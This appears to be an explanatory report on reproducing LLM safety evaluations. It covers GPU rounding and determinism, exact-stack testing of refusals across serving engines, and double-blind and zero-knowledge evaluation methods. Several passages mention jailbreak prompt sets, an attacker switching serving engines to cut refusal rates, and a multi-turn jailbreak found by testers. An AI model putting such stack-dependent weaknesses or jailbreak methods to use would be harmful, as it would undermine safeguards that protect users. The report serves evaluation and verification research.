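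Different NVIDIA chips can produce different bits because NVIDIA's library uses different kernels on them, and because their tensor cores, the units that do fast matrix multiplication, follow undocumented rounding rules that vary by generation. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids both problems. It uses only ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit, and it sets the order of addition based only on the size of the matrices. The matrix multiplications they tested then gave identical bits on all three chips. Attention still runs on standard kernels, which left one disagreement in the experiment, a tied token in one answer that didn't affect the final result. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works across chips from different manufacturers.

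### Predicting a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes leaving the original run unchanged, recording how it was done, and having the checker reproduce its rounding. The method is meant for verifying an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development. An inspector would need to confirm that a data centre had run the computation it declared, and small unexplained differences would make it easier for a dishonest operator to hide things. The same method could in principle check a published evaluation.

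The checker needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during a run, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The checker can then rerun the computation on the same type of chip, or on an ordinary processor (a CPU) using Cankaya's emulator.

The emulator rounds as the GPU does at every step. When an A100's tensor core adds a group of products, it lines them up against the largest one and cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window, and the emulator does the same. GPUs have their own approximations of functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded a chip's output for every possible 32-bit input to its exponential function, producing a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also has to add numbers in the same order as the kernel, so Cankaya catalogued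 which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix size.

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the emulator exactly reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 for the feed-forward part of a layer. It also made no errors in 71 million intermediate values from the more complicated attention part, and Cankaya validated a complete pass through all 36 layers. This is strong evidence that what looks like hardware noise is predictable, at least for this kind of model on NVIDIA chips. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya also has not emulated the proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's library sometimes uses on H100-generation chips for texts shorter than 250 tokens, which include many refusal prompts.

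Emulation is slow, but a checker can test a random sample of records. If an operator misreports a fraction *p* of its records and the checker tests *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Checking 3,200 records would catch an operator who misreports one in a thousand about 96% of the time. The operator needs to store only a hash of one set of values from the last layer, not all the intermediate values, because almost any earlier difference in the arithmetic would change the hash.

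If rounding is predictable, a checker can also use it to learn about the setup that produced it. In an earlier post, *How a Bug of AI Hardware May Become a Feature for AI*, Cankaya sorted settings by whether a checker could detect a change in them. On identical hardware, a checker can detect any change that affects the arithmetic. On different hardware without emulation, a checker can still detect a different model, input, quantization method or attention algorithm, but differences between the chips hide subtler changes, such as a different batch size. Splitting a model's layers among several GPUs in sequence was undetectable because it moves data without changing the arithmetic.

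The post also listed batch size as undetectable while the model is reading the prompt. But in Cankaya's later paper, the effect disappeared only for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so batch size probably does matter for typical safety prompts. Software updates can matter more. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. An outsider who has only a "latest" tag, like Banterhearts', can't tell which kind of update came between the original run and the reproduction.

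A model's outputs give some information about the machine that produced them, even without records from the operator. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) identified the real hardware platform with 83.9% to 100% accuracy using access to the model's internals. With access only to outputs, the method did up to three times better than random guessing, which is far too unreliable to settle a dispute about what a provider was running.

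### Deterministic modes in current engines

Developers also want identical results for their own work, because reinforcement learning works better when the engine that generates a model's answers and the software that trains on them compute the same probabilities, and because bugs are easier to find when engineers can repeat a failure. Partly for these reasons, He's method reached widely used engines within months.

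vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page in the engine's manual, describes a mode that users switch on with one setting. It is still in beta. vLLM at first limited it to recent NVIDIA data-centre chips such as the H100, but it now also covers older NVIDIA chips, several AMD chips and Intel's GPUs. Huawei's Ascend chips need vLLM's separate library of operations. SGLang has had a similar mode since September 2025, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists options for AMD and Ascend chips too. For llama.cpp, a contributor on GitHub (2025) proposed a deterministic mode for NVIDIA GPUs and noted that the program was already deterministic on CPUs.

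vLLM's mode for reproducible results supports many chips, but vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An outsider who turns on the mode on an AMD chip can get the same answers every day, but those answers may still differ from the ones the original evaluator gets on an NVIDIA chip.

The deterministic modes also don't always work as intended on a single machine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang developers' first tests, which used only one 8-billion-parameter model. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Yang, In and Zhang tried vLLM's initial code on several small models in *Batch-invariance* (2025) and found that none of them was batch invariant. *Investigating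 Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on one type of NVIDIA chip but passed on others.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of recent versions of both engines. The test compared the model's complete set of next-token scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the size of the chunks the engine split a long prompt into, whether the engine read a passage as a prompt or generated it, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. The table shows how many comparisons matched with the deterministic modes on. FA3 and Triton are alternative implementations of attention.

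| Model | Engine and attention | Batch | Prompt pieces | Read or generated | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
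| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The modes mostly worked for Llama but failed in every category for Gemma. One reason is that some of Gemma's layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text, and FA3's method for handling this depends on the longest text in the batch, so a long prompt elsewhere in the batch can change the calculation. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Mismatched scores also don't always produce different words. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that switching on a deterministic mode is enough. Running a few of the test prompts both alone and in a large batch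 would take little compute, but it would check only the first of the four columns.

Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used software to prove that it always will, given some assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. The proof covers one GPU in one fixed configuration and doesn't extend to other hardware.

### The cost in speed

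Horace He's first version took 55 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26, and an improved version took 42. SGLang's developers reduced the average slowdown to about 34% but still recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant versions of three common operations and found that they took 2.12 to 5.61 times as long as the standard ones.

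The slowdown is harder to justify for a company serving the public. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if a single request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In its test, this cut the server's output by 56%. Providers therefore have little reason to offer the option, and an outsider who rents a model can't switch it on.

Newer designs have weakened this objection. CoRun pads batches to a fixed size so that it can keep most of the fast kernels. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then checks it against a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that differs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole system with minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek wrote a second attention kernel that spreads the work over more cores while keeping the first one's order of addition.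 These kernels took expert work and were written for DeepSeek's own models, so other providers would have to adapt them.

The slowdown from deterministic mode hardly matters to someone running a safety test on their own machine. In Horace He's timings, the mode added 16 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, which is a larger job than many refusal tests.

### Repeating a faulty setup exactly

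A more serious limitation is that most outside reruns change things that no deterministic mode covers. vLLM and llama.cpp use different kernels, so their results will normally differ in the last digits even if each engine's own results are repeatable. ReproFuse and Cankaya's emulator extend exact matching to several NVIDIA chips, but only for someone who uses or imitates the same kernels. An outsider with a different engine or another manufacturer's chip still has to decide whether an inexact match is close enough.

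Even a perfect match shows only that two people ran the same computation. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. A wrong chat template or an unnoticed repetition penalty would also affect every run the same way. If Targon's deployment of R1 had been bitwise reproducible, an outsider using it with Jose's settings and random seeds would have got exactly the same illegible text he did, and might have taken that as confirmation.

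Exact repetition also doesn't make a single run more representative. He's kernels gave the same answer about Feynman 1,000 times, but another set of batch-invariant kernels that adds numbers in a different fixed order might give a different answer just as consistently. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, rounding determines which of the two a deterministic greedy run records. Sampling several answers to each prompt would show that both were likely. Evaluators can do this and keep exact repetition, because the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang both accept a random seed at temperatures above zero, so an outsider with the same setup can reproduce every sample.

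## The case for testing the stack that users will meet

A company that deploys a chatbot needs to know whether the model will refuse harmful requests on the company's own servers. Even a highly reproducible score from someone else's machine may not predict this. Supporters of exact-stack testing hold that a score describes a model and its stack together, so a different result on another stack doesn't contradict the first.

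Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, calls this "exact-stack validation". A company that changes how it runs a model should repeat its safety tests under the new conditions and include some ordinary quiz questions, to tell a change in refusals from a general change in the model's answers. That paper studies batch size, which had only small effects. The strongest evidence for the principle is Banterhearts' comparison of three serving programs, *Technical Report 136*. The comparison is not independent support, because Kadadekar's *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints* lists the Banterhearts reports as Kadadekar's own research.

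### Three small models on one laptop

Banterhearts gave each model the same 868 prompts in four configurations, two under Ollama and one each under vLLM and TGI. Of these, 400 were quiz questions and 468 tested safety. The safety prompts were the 100 AdvBench requests, 248 questions about social bias and common misconceptions, and 120 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak set presented each of 30 harmful requests once directly and once with each of three tricks for getting around the model's training, such as role-play.

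| Model | Measure | Ollama 4-bit | Ollama 8-bit | vLLM 16-bit | TGI 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Overall safety score | 85.8% | 87.6% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| | AdvBench refusals | 88% | 95% | 54% | 54% |
| | Jailbreak refusals | 92.5% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| | Quiz answers correct | 32.3% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Overall safety score | 80.3% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
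| | AdvBench refusals | 54% | 49% | 69% | 69% |
| | Jailbreak refusals | 89.2% | 94.2% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| | Quiz answers correct | 64.8% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Overall safety score | 81.8% | 84.8% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| | AdvBench refusals | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| | Jailbreak refusals | 63.3% | 71.7% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| | Quiz answers correct | 60.3% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

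A company that tested Llama 3.2 1B under Ollama would have seen it refuse nearly every jailbreak prompt. If the company had then deployed it the way Banterhearts ran vLLM, the same grader would have found refusals to only half of them. The quiz scores would not have revealed the problem, but they had little room to fall because the model got only about a third of the questions right, and guessing on four-option questions gets a quarter.

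Llama 3.2 3B refused fewer jailbreak prompts under vLLM and TGI than under Ollama, but it refused more of the AdvBench requests, so the results don't mean that Ollama is generally safer. The model's overall score fell by only about six points because the two changes partly cancelled out.

Banterhearts ran each configuration once. An earlier study in the same project used the same tests with Ollama at 4 bits, and most of its scores were within five points of the new ones. However, Llama 3.2 3B refused 47% of the AdvBench requests in the earlier study and 54% in the later one, with a similar change on jailbreaks, although both studies used temperature zero. Scores can therefore differ by about seven points without a change of serving program. This makes the Qwen results hard to interpret, especially as vLLM and TGI differed by 12 points on jailbreaks. But a seven-point variation is too small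 to explain a fall from over 92% to 50%.

### What changed along with the serving program

Banterhearts' preferred explanation is the chat template. Ollama uses GGUF weight files, which include a template, while vLLM and TGI take theirs from the model's files on Hugging Face. If the two templates format a request differently, the result may not resemble the conversations in which the model was trained to refuse. Ollama's answers shared only 20% to 28% of their words with those from vLLM and TGI, whereas answers from the two Ollama configurations shared 67% with each other.

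Banterhearts lists this explanation as "supported but not proven", although the project's *Conclusive Report 134-137* then treats it as the cause. The weight format, tokenizer, template and engine all changed together. The source of the Llama weights also changed, with vLLM and TGI using copies uploaded by the company Unsloth and Ollama using its own library. The listed settings cover temperature, seed and answer length but not the repetition penalty, which Ollama applies by default.

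Precision is the least likely cause. The project's earlier study ran Ollama at seven precision levels, and Llama 3.2 1B kept 98.4% of its baseline safety score at 4 bits. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) used 16-bit weights throughout and still found that Llama 3.2 1B's scores shifted under Ollama but hardly moved under vLLM, though it included no refusal tests.

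Sending requests to the wrong address, or endpoint, is a much simpler mistake that could also produce such a gap. According to documentation from NVIDIA, vLLM applies the chat template at its chat endpoint but forwards text exactly as received at its plain completions endpoint. In the forum thread *vLLM output vs Ollama*, a user describes unknowingly switching to the plain endpoint when moving a project from Ollama to vLLM. The model answered the question and then kept going into gibberish. Banterhearts doesn't name the endpoint it used. If it used the plain one, the models may have received the harmful requests without a template.

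A fairly easy experiment could test whether the template is responsible for the difference in refusals: capture the exact text that Ollama passes to Llama 3.2 1B, including the markers, and send it to vLLM's plain endpoint. If jailbreak refusals went back above 90%, the template was responsible, and if they stayed near 50%, it wasn't. Banterhearts instead suggests comparing the Hugging Face template with the one inside the GGUF file. That might miss the problem, because Ollama's template and the file's own aren't necessarily identical, as a reply in another forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, points out.

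A company choosing between two serving programs may not care which component is responsible for a difference in results. Masoudian and colleagues argue that anyone who picks Ollama has to accept converted weights, so the effect of conversion belongs in the comparison. This is a good argument for testing the exact stack, but it also limits how useful the Banterhearts result is to other people. If using the wrong endpoint caused that result, a company that uses vLLM's chat endpoint would never see the 50% figure.

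### Harmful answers or merely broken ones

Banterhearts' phrase-matching grader would count a rambling, useless answer as compliance. Its other grader, a Qwen model acting as a judge, agreed with the first only slightly more often than chance. The published figures don't include the judge's own scores, but readers can calculate them from those figures.

Agreement beyond chance, known as kappa, is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of answers on which the graders agreed and *c* is the share expected by chance. For vLLM, *a* was 0.674 and kappa was 0.130, so *c* must have been about 0.625. The value of *c* depends only on the shares of answers that phrase matching (*p*) and the judge (*q*) labeled safe: *c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Phrase matching labeled 63.6% of the vLLM answers safe across the three models, so the judge must have labeled about 96% of them safe.

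The same calculation gives about 94% for TGI and 99% for each Ollama configuration. Moving from Ollama to vLLM or TGI lowered scores under both grading methods, but how serious the drop looks depends on the method. The refusal rate fell by 17 to 23 points by phrase matching, while the share of safe answers fell by only 3 or 4 points by the judge's labels.

The judge may have been too lenient. It was a small model itself, and its score depends on how the project counted partial refusals and unclear replies. But the same pattern would also appear if the models under vLLM and TGI often wrote text that neither refused nor helped a criminal. Reading 50 of the disputed answers would probably show which explanation is right.

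*SafeStart* (2026) reports a similar disagreement about another serving change. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their components, called experts, for each token, and a provider can save computation by using fewer. Cutting the number from eight to two raised one model's attack success rate from 1.3% to 31.6% according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, but by only 1.5 points according to a classifier from the HarmBench test suite. Of the 147 answers that newly counted as harmful under Llama Guard, 67 were degenerate text. Similarly, a manual review in Kadadekar's batch-size paper found that 46 of 63 apparent changes in behaviour were grading errors.

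A company should still test the stack that users will meet, but it should read some of the model's answers before concluding that a new stack has made the model dangerous.

### One Claude model, several channels

The provider of a hosted model can change the stack without the customer knowing. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September of that year.

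The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On Anthropic's own service, it initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The second and third faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

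An outsider who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI that August would therefore have learned little about the answers Anthropic's direct customers were getting. Testing Anthropic's own service might also have been misleading, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send the follow-ups there too. One evaluator could have hit the fault repeatedly while another never saw it.

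Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks and safety evaluations, missed the problem. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous testing matters because a single test on the production stack on 4 August, the day before the first fault began, would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's account gives no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faults affected safety as well as quality.

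Users reported other differences in forum comments in 2026. One said that Claude on Bedrock always answered a particular prompt correctly, while Anthropic's own service did so about 70% of the time. Another found that Claude Opus 4.6 inserted irrelevant words, such as "cliff" and "pigeons", when requests reached Anthropic through OpenRouter, but not when they went directly. These reports cover only a few prompts, and the first user considered such cases fairly inconsequential. One commenter guessed that the different chips were responsible, but outsiders cannot check this.

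### Choosing a setup to fit the claim

The users' own stack isn't the right one for every test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches three kinds of claim with suitable setups. It mostly covers the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model), but the same reasoning applies to the engine and template.

| Claim | Suitable setup | What to report |
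|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, effort and budget, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Those shared conditions, the cost, and known limitations |
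| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness, and the effort or budget allowed |

OpenAI comes close to exact-stack testing for the first kind of claim. It asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on that interface. But an evaluator comparing two systems has to use the same setup for both, even if neither system's customers use it.

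Safeguard testers have to imitate attackers, who may go to more trouble than ordinary users. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a custom harness that kept the jailbreak going over many turns. They could have underestimated the attack if they had only tried simple prompts through the normal interface.

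With open weights, an attacker can also choose the engine, the template and the system prompt. If the Banterhearts figures are right, the relevant jailbreak refusal rate for Llama 3.2 1B is the 50% measured under vLLM and TGI, even if every honest user runs Ollama, because an attacker would switch to one of those engines.

OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, such as a tendency to deceive. Nobody has yet settled whether an evaluator testing for it should copy the typical deployment, look for the worst case, or vary the setup to see if the behaviour persists.

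### When users run many different stacks

A developer that releases open weights can't test the stack its users will meet, because they will use many combinations of engine, version, precision and template. The developer also can't assume that results from one engine will hold on the others. Pape and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B resisted jailbreaks consistently across six engines, while the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by 8.9 points.

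Companies that test their exact stack also need outside reruns on other stacks to learn which details to hold fixed. *Conclusive Report 134-137* lists the graphics card and driver, the exact version of the weights, the serving program and its version, the source of the chat template, the graders and the sampling settings. The template is on the list because Banterhearts compared several serving programs. A team that used only Ollama would have measured an overall safety score of 86% to 88% for Llama 3.2 1B and had no reason to suspect the template. The list leaves out the endpoint, which may matter just as much.

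Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found another hidden dependence by changing stacks while testing whether small models could call tools, for example to run code. Ollama rejected the requests before they reached two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because its settings marked those models as unable to use tools. The testing software recorded each rejection as an ordinary reply containing no tool call, so the models appeared to make no valid calls. With the same weight files, llama.cpp accepted the request and returned text. By default, vLLM rejected the request for a different reason, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text.

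In a safety test of agents, an error like this would make a model look harmless, because a model that never receives its tools can't misuse them and would score zero for harmful actions. The score would be accurate for people using that version of Ollama in the same way, but badly misleading for anyone who moved the model to another engine.

The exact-stack view also makes it too easy to dismiss a failed rerun. If a different stack always means a different question, no outsider can contradict a published score. Jose's findings about DeepSeek R1 were probably true of Targon's deployment, and someone could have defended them on that basis. But the paper drew conclusions about reasoning models, and nostalgebraist's rerun was a fair test of those conclusions.

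Authors can prevent this by saying in advance which stacks their claim covers. If a company reports that its assistant refused 92% of harmful requests on its own servers in March, a rerun on a laptop doesn't test that claim. But if a developer releases weights and says the model refuses 92% of such requests, users will reasonably expect a similar rate from any properly configured engine. A careful rerun that gets 50% is then evidence against the developer's claim, even if both measurements are correct.

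Published reruns could also reduce the testing a company needs to do on its exact stack. Running a full safety evaluation after every software update isn't practical. If outsiders have found that a model's refusals stay steady across several engines, a small set of prompts may be enough after a routine change. For a model whose refusals vary, such as Llama 3.2 1B, the company should repeat the whole test and read a sample of the answers.

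## The case for controlled access instead of open reruns

The developers of the leading closed models won't release the weights, and evaluators may have good reasons to keep their prompts secret too. Supporters of controlled access therefore want vetted evaluators to run the tests under conditions that protect both the weights and the prompts. On this view, open reruns are useful for small open-weight models and harmless prompts, but they can't be the main way to reproduce evaluations of frontier models.

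### When a model has already seen the test

A model that was trained on the test questions can score well by remembering the answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found that leakage inflates scores, more so for larger models.

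Contamination may affect refusal tests differently. A bare list of harmful requests contains no examples of refusals, so accidentally training on a web page that includes AdvBench might barely change a model's score. The bigger risk is that a developer uses the published requests in safety training, with a refusal as the correct answer to each. The model would then refuse those exact requests but might still answer similar requests that are worded differently.

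To find out whether a model has merely learned the published prompts, someone has to test it on comparable prompts that its developer has never seen. Rerunning the original test wouldn't reveal this, because an outsider who runs the same prompts on the same weights should get the same inflated score, even on a very different serving stack.

When a developer hosts the model, the evaluator has to send it every prompt in readable form, so the developer can see the prompts even if they are never published. The developer can promise by contract not to log anything, but the evaluator can't check that no prompt ends up in later training data. Evaluators of open-weight models can avoid this problem by running the evaluation on their own machines.

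Some test material could also help people do harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with a centre at NIST and tried it on about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale AI says it is withholding the questions because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, but publishing them with expert answers would presumably also help people who want to do harm. The misuse argument applies to only part of a typical safety evaluation. A criminal would learn nothing from a one-line AdvBench request, but might want to steal a working jailbreak or the answer it produces.

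### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Until recently, either the evaluator had to show the developer the prompts or the developer had to show the evaluator the weights. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and four partners had found a way to avoid both. The partners were OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI); MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

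The method relies on a secure enclave, a locked-down computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the company that owns the data centre can't read the contents. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software it has loaded, called an attestation, which lets people check remotely what is running. The hash alone shows only that the software hasn't changed. To learn which software it is, someone has to rebuild it from the public source code and get the same hash. This is bitwise reproducibility applied to the program instead of the model's answers.

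In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one side rents the enclave and can switch the machine off, but has no other privileges. Both sides then request the attestation and check it. If their programs have to work together closely, each side can give the other a mock version of its model or test to practise on. They upload the real weights, prompts and code only after these checks, and nothing runs until each side has approved the other's code.

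The code may contain trade secrets, so either side can redact parts of it. A checking tool then confirms that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on, and the two sides then shut the enclave down.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model small enough to run on a single NVIDIA H100. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

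| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Supplied them | Could not see them |
| Prompts | Could not see them | Encrypted and submitted them |
| Model's answers | Could not see them | Decrypted and graded them |
| Code that ran the model | Supplied it | Could not inspect all of it |
| Attestation | Signed and verified it through Google's own services | Relied on those services |

Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a refusal rate or any other safety score for Gemini. The pilot's main finding was that two organisations could protect real secrets from each other this way. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used only public material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tested GPT-2, an old open model, on five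 rows of a public biology dataset. Computing power wasn't the main obstacle in either trial. NVIDIA estimated in 2023 that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of human effort.

The last two rows of the table weaken the guarantee. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary functions. Replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses a private signing key.

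An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the customer. Here Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, and its own services verified the enclave. AVERI still had much better protection than if it had sent prompts through Google's ordinary service. But the technical report does not support the announcement's unqualified claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts."

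An attestation covers only the copy of Gemini in the enclave, which is the more important limit for anyone who wants to know how the model behaves for its users. Customers reach Gemini through Google's normal service, which may use different chips, settings and filters. A supporter of exact-stack testing would want evidence that the enclave copy and the public service behave alike. The evaluator would have to rely on Google's assurance or check by sending some less sensitive prompts through the public service.

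### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Cryptography can link the tested model to the served one without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true, and a zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to test scores.

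Suppose a developer has a model *f* with secret weights *W* and wants to prove what it answers to a prompt *x*. The developer converts the model's calculations into a list of arithmetic conditions, called a circuit, which all hold only if every step is correct. A setup step turns the circuit into two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. For each prompt, the developer publishes the answer *f*(*x*, *W*), a hash of the weights *H*(*W*), and a proof that weights with that hash produced that answer. Anyone with the checking key can check the proof without seeing *W*.

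The developer can release all the answers and proofs, so that readers can calculate their own statistics. Or it can keep the answers hidden and publish only the final score, with a further proof that grading and averaging those answers gives that score. The second option works best with a simple grader. If the grader is another language model, its calculations need proofs too.

Months later, a customer who gets a worrying answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. Random challenges would make it risky to test one model and serve another. The developer can answer customers immediately and generate the proof afterwards.

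The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to generate a proof. The largest language model in South and colleagues' tests had only 250,000 parameters, and proving a single step of its output took 2,781 seconds and a proving key of 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took under three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so an answer of 256 tokens, the limit in Banterhearts' tests, would have taken about eight days if the proofs ran one after another. Running them in parallel on more machines would be faster but would not reduce the total computation. A model with a billion parameters is 4,000 times larger, and the resources needed for a proof rise roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

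These are 2024 figures for a general-purpose system, so they may greatly overstate what a specialised one would require today. South and colleagues themselves thought the method was too slow for frontier models at the time.

The system's proofs also hold only within certain accuracy bounds, because it quantizes the model's values to fit them into the circuit. The proof might therefore cover an answer slightly different from the one the customer received, much as a change of chip can slightly alter a model's answer.

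*P⁴Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) uses zero-knowledge proofs for a narrower purpose. The problems are published, but the answers are kept private. A model's provider submits a proof that the model's answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. This takes much less computation than proving all the calculations inside the model, because the provider only needs to prove that the answer passes the test.

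This works because Zhao and colleagues chose problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one type, the task is to find true or false values that make a long logical formula true. In the other, the discrete logarithm problem, the task is to take given numbers *g*, *h* and *p* and find an exponent *x* such that *g*^*x* and *h* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Checking either answer takes a short, mechanical calculation. In experiments with frontier models, the benchmark distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, and the proofs remained practical.

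This approach would be hard to adapt to refusals. No short calculation can determine whether a reply to a request for a nerve agent is a refusal, and the prompts in a safety test often need protecting. A correct answer to a P4Bench problem also doesn't prove that a language model found it, since an ordinary solver might have. Showing where the answer came from would again require the kind of proof that takes a lot of computation.

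### Which parts of a benchmark to publish

An evaluator can keep prompts secret and still publish a great deal. Truong and colleagues argue that a benchmark's content should be private and its design public. The content includes the prompts, the reference answers, the rule for matching a model's output to those answers, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

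They take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. They also discuss NIST's tests of face recognition software, which use secret images and published protocols. Stanford's HELM, a set of language-model tests, is at the open extreme. Its prompts, answers and scoring code are public, so anyone can rerun the tests and any developer can train on them.

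AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT does because a hosted model's developer could keep a copy of every prompt, while a student remembers only a few questions. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators regularly replace hidden questions and limit how often they test each model on them. Advocates of full openness would instead keep adding new public questions. This would still let outsiders rerun the tests, but each set of questions would give uncontaminated results for only a short time.

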